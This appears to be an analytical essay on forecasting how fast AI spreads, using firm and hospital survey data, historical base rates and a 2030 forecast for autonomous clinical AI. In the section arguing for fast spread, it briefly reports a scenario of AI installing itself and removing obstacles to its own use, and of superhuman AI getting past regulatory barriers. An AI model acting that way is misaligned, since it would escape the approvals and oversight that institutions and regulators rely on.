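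Even the direction of the 2023 forecast error is uncertain. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites an estimate that the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 to 5.4 percent between September 2023 and February 2024. By that estimate, use grew 46 percent and firms' forecasts were too low. The two calculations may average the surveys differently. Because so few firms used AI, a one-point change in the measured share is enough to change whether the forecasts look too high or too low.

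Firms' plans predicted their AI use much better by late 2025. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) shows that about 18 percent of firms were using AI at the end of the year and 21 percent expected to be using it within six months. In the second quarter of 2026, just over 21 percent were using it. A forecast of no change would have been about 3 points too low. Firms in finance and in professional services still underestimated how much their AI use would grow.

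Highfill and Samuels suggest that businesses may be learning to judge where AI is useful to them, but they want a longer data series to confirm it. The latest data suggest that firms may be starting to underestimate their future AI use again. In Census Bureau surveys from December 2025 to early May 2026, 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months. By September, about 24 percent were already using it.

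Because the survey adopted a broader question in November 2025, forecasts made before the change for dates after it would look far too low, even if every firm had predicted its own behavior perfectly. For example, a firm that answered in July 2025 was forecasting under the narrow wording, but the survey six months later used the broad one.

The same-growth rule has a mixed record on this series. The share rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 5.7 percent a year later, so the rule would have predicted 7.7 percent for September 2025. The actual share was about 9.6 percent, according to figures from Allen. Repeating the logistic growth rate instead of the gain in points gives 8.7 percent, which halves the error because the yearly gain is still growing early in an S-curve. The rule did well over shorter periods. Under the broad wording, the averages for successive 12-week periods were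 17.9, 18.9, 20.8 and 23.3 percent. Repeating the previous gain would have underestimated the third by 0.9 points and the fourth by 0.6.

### Hospitals' plans for generative AI

In the 2024 AHA IT survey, Everson and colleagues found that 31.5 percent of hospitals had generative AI in their EHRs and another 24.7 percent planned to have it within a year, for a projected total of 56 percent. The comparable share in 2025 was 61 percent, about 5 points higher. Richwine and colleagues write that adoption "far exceeded projections", but they compare the projection with a 77 percent figure that uses a broader definition of adoption. The change in definition accounts for about three quarters of their 21-point gap.

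The small error in the total may hide larger errors about individual hospitals, because hospitals that adopted unexpectedly can offset those that planned to adopt but didn't. If every hospital that planned to adopt did so, and nobody dropped out, the extra 5 points came from hospitals that had answered "later", "never" or "don't know", and about one in nine of those adopted. If only 80 percent of the planners followed through, more than one in five of the others must have adopted for the total to reach 61 percent.

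Hospitals' plans are a less dependable guide to adoption within subgroups. In 2024, 41 percent of nonprofit hospitals already used generative AI and 21 percent planned to within a year. Among for-profit hospitals, 6.5 percent used it and 51 percent planned to, so nearly all of their projected adoption depended on their carrying out those plans.

The same-growth rule can't be applied to generative AI in hospitals because the survey first measured it in 2024. For predictive AI, a rise from 66 to 71 percent implies 76 percent in 2025, but the published figure was 57 percent. Most of that 19-point miss comes from the new questionnaire, which would have made even a good forecast wrong.

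### The end of radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, predicted that advances in image recognition would soon make radiologists obsolete, and said people should stop training them. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) contrasts this forecast with the American College of Radiology's statement in 2026 that workforce shortages were the profession's biggest challenge.

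Hinton's forecast came from one person and had no stated probability, so it is weak evidence of how well panels or forecasting tournaments predict AI adoption. It does show a common error, which is to predict what will happen to jobs from adoption alone. By 2025, 55 percent of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images, but finding an abnormality on a scan is only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also weigh ambiguous results, work with other clinicians, talk to patients and carry legal responsibility.

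### Where the errors came from

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 1978: CT scanners by 1980 | up to 2,500 | 1,471 | Large hospitals had already bought |
| Ford and colleagues, 2006: small practices with EHRs, 2014 | about 62% | 54–61% of offices | Two errors that offset |
| Their 2009 update, same year | 47% | 54–61% of offices | Policy, and a model fitted to a slow period |
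| Congressional Budget Office, 2009: doctors with EHRs, 2014 | 85% | 61% of offices | Policy: response to payments |
| Expert panel, 2010: primary care EHRs, 2012 | 38% | 40% | Small error |
| Firms' plans, late 2023: growth in AI use | over 25% | 14% or 46% | Very few users |
| Firms' plans, late 2025: AI use in mid-2026 | 21% | just over 21% | Small error |
| Hospitals' plans, 2024: generative AI in the EHR, 2025 | 56% | 61% | Adoption by hospitals without plans |

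Forecasts based on stated plans looked six months to a year ahead and missed by 5 points or less. Forecasts made four or more years ahead missed by between a few points and 24. Stated plans therefore seem like a good basis for forecasting adoption a year ahead, especially once it is above about 10 percent, but they can't replace a model for five-year forecasts because institutions rarely know what they will buy that far ahead.

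The largest error for doctors' offices came from misjudging the effect of policy, and a more elaborate diffusion equation would not have prevented it. The budget office published separate forecasts with and without the law, so later researchers could see that its mistake lay mostly in the 45-point effect it assumed for the payments. Such a mistake is much harder to find when a forecaster includes the policy assumption in a single growth rate.

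## Deciding how far history applies to AI

Without subsidies, hospitals would have adopted electronic health records at a rate of about 0.3 a year. Predictive AI has spread at close to that pace, and generative AI spread four times as fast in the only year measured so far. Which pace a forecaster should use depends on whether AI faces the same obstacles as earlier technologies.

### The case for slow spread

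In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet and argue that it will spread slowly. They expect its economic effects to take decades even if models keep improving quickly, because companies have to build products, people have to decide to use them, and organizations, habits and sometimes laws have to change.

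Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety limits how fast AI is adopted in high-risk work. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Complex models are harder to test. Epic's sepsis model looked accurate in the company's own tests partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

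In ordinary work, the organization limits how fast AI is adopted. Much of what staff know is unwritten, and privacy concerns discourage sharing it, so each organization has to learn for itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe knowledge work as deciding, executing and delivering. AI speeds up executing, but they think better models alone won't automate deciding or delivering.

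One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, since a slow start is consistent with AI being either continuous with them or different.

### The case for fast spread

AI needs little new equipment because it runs on existing digital infrastructure, and people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training, as Appel, McCrory and colleagues point out in the *Anthropic Economic Index report*. Anthropic sells AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. In a 2025 guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in their newsletter of the same name, they write that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

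Competition may also push institutions to adopt. The evidence for this from hospitals is weak, since Friebel and colleagues found that for-profit hospitals not owned by private equity had integrated far less AI than not-for-profit ones.

The strongest claim is that a capable enough AI system could install itself by learning an organization's routines on the job and removing the obstacles to its own use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), traces this claim to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. No earlier technology could do this. Factory managers, for example, had to work out for themselves how to rearrange a plant around electric motors.

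Tom Davidson's takeoff model covers something narrower than this idea, though Sarma and colleagues write that it formalizes it. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His median estimate is about three years, largely because AI speeds up AI research in the model. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized them. The model leaves out the delay before they do so.

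Davidson gives a separate, tentative estimate of that delay in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. If AI does what people intend, he expects its deployment to grow from 20 percent to more than 95 percent of economic tasks in about ten years. He expects the usual lags, resistance from workers and organizations that AI would replace, and caution about handing over decisions. But he allows that superhuman AI might get past these barriers quickly, for instance by persuading regulators with honest arguments.

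Davidson, who wrote the best-known model of fast AI progress, expects AI deployment to go from 20 to 95 percent of work tasks in ten years, a logistic growth rate of about 0.43 a year. Electric motors' share of factory power grew at 0.13, which would take 33 years to cover the same range. Davidson therefore expects AI to spread about three times as fast as electricity did, though the comparison is rough because tasks and horsepower are different measures of depth. If deployment kept pace with Davidson's three-year estimate for capability, as self-installing AI might allow, the rate would be about 1.4.

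### Does first use predict depth?

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, yet it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on a given day. OpenAI then made ChatGPT select the model automatically, and use of thinking models rose sharply. By changing a default setting, the vendor quickly deepened use in a way that few users had done on their own.

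The share of working hours spent using generative AI has since grown faster than the share of workers who use it. By August 2026 generative AI took up about 5.3 percent of working hours, at least 50 percent more than two years earlier, while the share of workers using it for their job rose by only about a quarter, from 33 to 40.5 percent. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two estimates of hours may use different methods, and the later one fell by one percentage point between May and August 2026. A forecaster should still project the share of workers and the share of hours separately.

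### Does AI lower the cost of integration?

The best evidence that AI can speed up large technical changes comes from software companies. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes converting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once to convert 535,496 lines of code, which took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, and says the company would never have spent that time. The new version introduced 19 known errors, which the team has fixed. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a model the company had not yet released.

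GitHub converted more than 800,000 lines of the software behind its Copilot assistant to Rust in about 14.5 weeks, using 128 sets of changes, while continuing to release new versions (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026). In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Toub writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists similar projects at Shopify, X and Discord.

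These projects had advantages that a hospital lacks. Bun had a test suite of about a million checks that worked whatever language the program was written in, so the AI could check its code immediately. Sumner could also approve the result himself. The English hospitals that installed chest-imaging AI needed approval at each trust, and no automatic test could show whether a new routine was safe.

AI agents could still shorten the technical part of that work. Suppose an installation takes 12 months, three of them spent connecting software. If agents did the connecting ten times as fast, the project would take a little over nine months. Cutting it to weeks would also require faster approvals, either because AI prepares the paperwork or because committees trust AI enough to ask for less.

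AI companies don't yet rely on AI to install itself. According to the 2025 guide, OpenAI was sending engineers to customers such as John Deere to help them adapt its models. Appel and colleagues found that 77 percent of business use through Anthropic's programming interface involved handing tasks over to the model, but that complex uses depended on giving it the right background information. To provide that information, some firms might first need to do expensive work to modernize their data.

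Evidence on this question goes out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers 19 percent slower, though the programmers believed they were faster. The rewrites came about a year later. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticized Google for withholding the code and logs of an operating system its agents had built for $916, but they accepted the growing evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck.

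### Do high-risk decisions follow the same curve as paperwork?

Administrative uses can spread quickly. Among hospitals with predictive AI, its use for billing grew at a rate of about 1.0 between 2023 and 2024. According to American Medical Association figures cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, the share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 to 12 percent over the same period, a rate of about 0.1.

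But clinical uses of AI as a whole have not spread that slowly. Hospitals use AI to predict inpatients' risks almost as often as to write notes, and the share of doctors using it to summarize research tripled between 2024 and 2026. In most of these uses, the AI informs a clinician, who then decides. It is therefore more useful to distinguish AI that advises from AI that acts on its own. The hospital surveys sort AI by task, so it is hard to tell from them which kind a hospital has.

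### Choosing a rate, a range and a trigger

These starting points combine the historical record with the evidence on AI:

| What to forecast | Starting rate | When to widen the range |
|---|---|---|
| First use of a tool inside software the institution already has | AI's own recent rate, checked against stated plans | More than a year ahead |
| First use of a tool that needs a new supplier and approvals | About 0.3 a year | If installation times start to fall |
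| Depth of use | 0.13 (electric motors) and 0.43 (Davidson), as separate scenarios | Always |
| AI acting without human approval | Zero until the rules allow it, then about 0.3 | If a major vendor or payer backs it |

A forecast of how deeply AI will be used should show two scenarios instead of one average. At a growth rate of 0.13, the share of working hours using generative AI would rise from 5.3 percent in August 2026 to about 10 percent in 2031. At 0.43, it would reach about 32 percent. A forecaster who gives the faster scenario a one-in-four chance gets an average of 15 percent, which matches neither scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Forecasters who accept this should publish both numbers and the probability of each.

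August 2028 would be a better time than August 2027 to check the same two rates against new survey data. By August 2027 the slow rate gives 6 percent of hours and the fast one 8, a difference that survey noise could hide. By August 2028 they give 7 and 12 percent, far enough apart for a survey result to make one rate much more likely than the other.

The time between signing a contract and using the tool is the measure to watch for first use. In England it was two to nine months. If hospitals routinely cut it to a few weeks, that would be direct evidence that AI lowers the cost of integration, and 0.3 would be too slow for tools from new suppliers.

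A new model's benchmark scores should matter much less. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their argument, because it concerns what happens after release. That goes a little too far, since some capabilities directly affect installation. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing slow forecasts once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. Although Sumner supervised the Bun rewrite, it easily meets the size requirement, so forecasters who adopted that criterion should already be reassessing.

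### Hospitals that let AI act alone by 2030

One example is the share of US acute care hospitals that will let AI act without a clinician's sign-off by late 2030. A hospital counts if at least one AI system orders a test, prescribes a drug or changes a treatment for real patients before a clinician has approved that particular action. AI used for notes, billing or scheduling doesn't count, and neither do devices that follow fixed rules. Software that reads retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease is also excluded, because it gives a result and leaves the treatment to a clinician. Including it would raise today's share by an unknown amount.

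No survey gives a starting point. The 54 percent of hospitals that used AI for clinical decision support in 2025 may have had a doctor approve every suggestion. Utah's prescribing pilot is run by a company, not a hospital. The share in late 2026 is probably below 0.5 percent, but some hospitals may allow more than they have announced. This table shows where different starting shares would lead in four years, with a ceiling of 100 percent:

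| Share in late 2026 | At 0.3 (EHRs without subsidy) | At 0.7 (EHRs with subsidy) | At 1.2 (generative AI in the EHR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 0.5% | 1.6% | 8% | 38% |
| 2% | 6% | 25% | 71% |

A reasonable forecast is about 4 percent, with an 80 percent chance that the true share is between 0.5 and 20 percent. These figures are judgments informed by the table, since a probability can't be calculated from it.

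The low end is plausible because a hospital needs legal permission, a willing malpractice insurer and its own committees' approval, and four years is a short time to get all three. Even the earliest sites in England first used their software with patients about ten months after the government launched its fund, and that software left the decision to staff.

The range extends to 20 percent because a single use in one department is enough to count, and because hospital systems decide for many hospitals at once. If a system of 100 hospitals allowed AI to renew routine prescriptions, that would add more than 2 percentage points. A large EHR vendor could add more by offering such a feature to all its customers.

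The range would need to be much higher for the same question about booking appointments, because two thirds of hospitals with predictive AI already used it for scheduling in 2024 and a wrong booking is easy to undo.

A survey that asked whether hospitals use AI without clinician sign-off would improve the forecast more than any refinement of the curve. If it found that 3 percent did in late 2028, the forecast for 2030 should rise to between 11 and 25 percent, using the two faster rates. If it found that less than 0.5 percent did, even the fastest rate would give only about 5 percent in 2030, and the top of the range should come down to that. Before then, the forecast should rise if a state lets hospitals use AI this way outside a pilot or if Medicare agrees to pay for care that no clinician approved. More hospitals adopting AI scribes shouldn't change it, since doctors still sign the notes.
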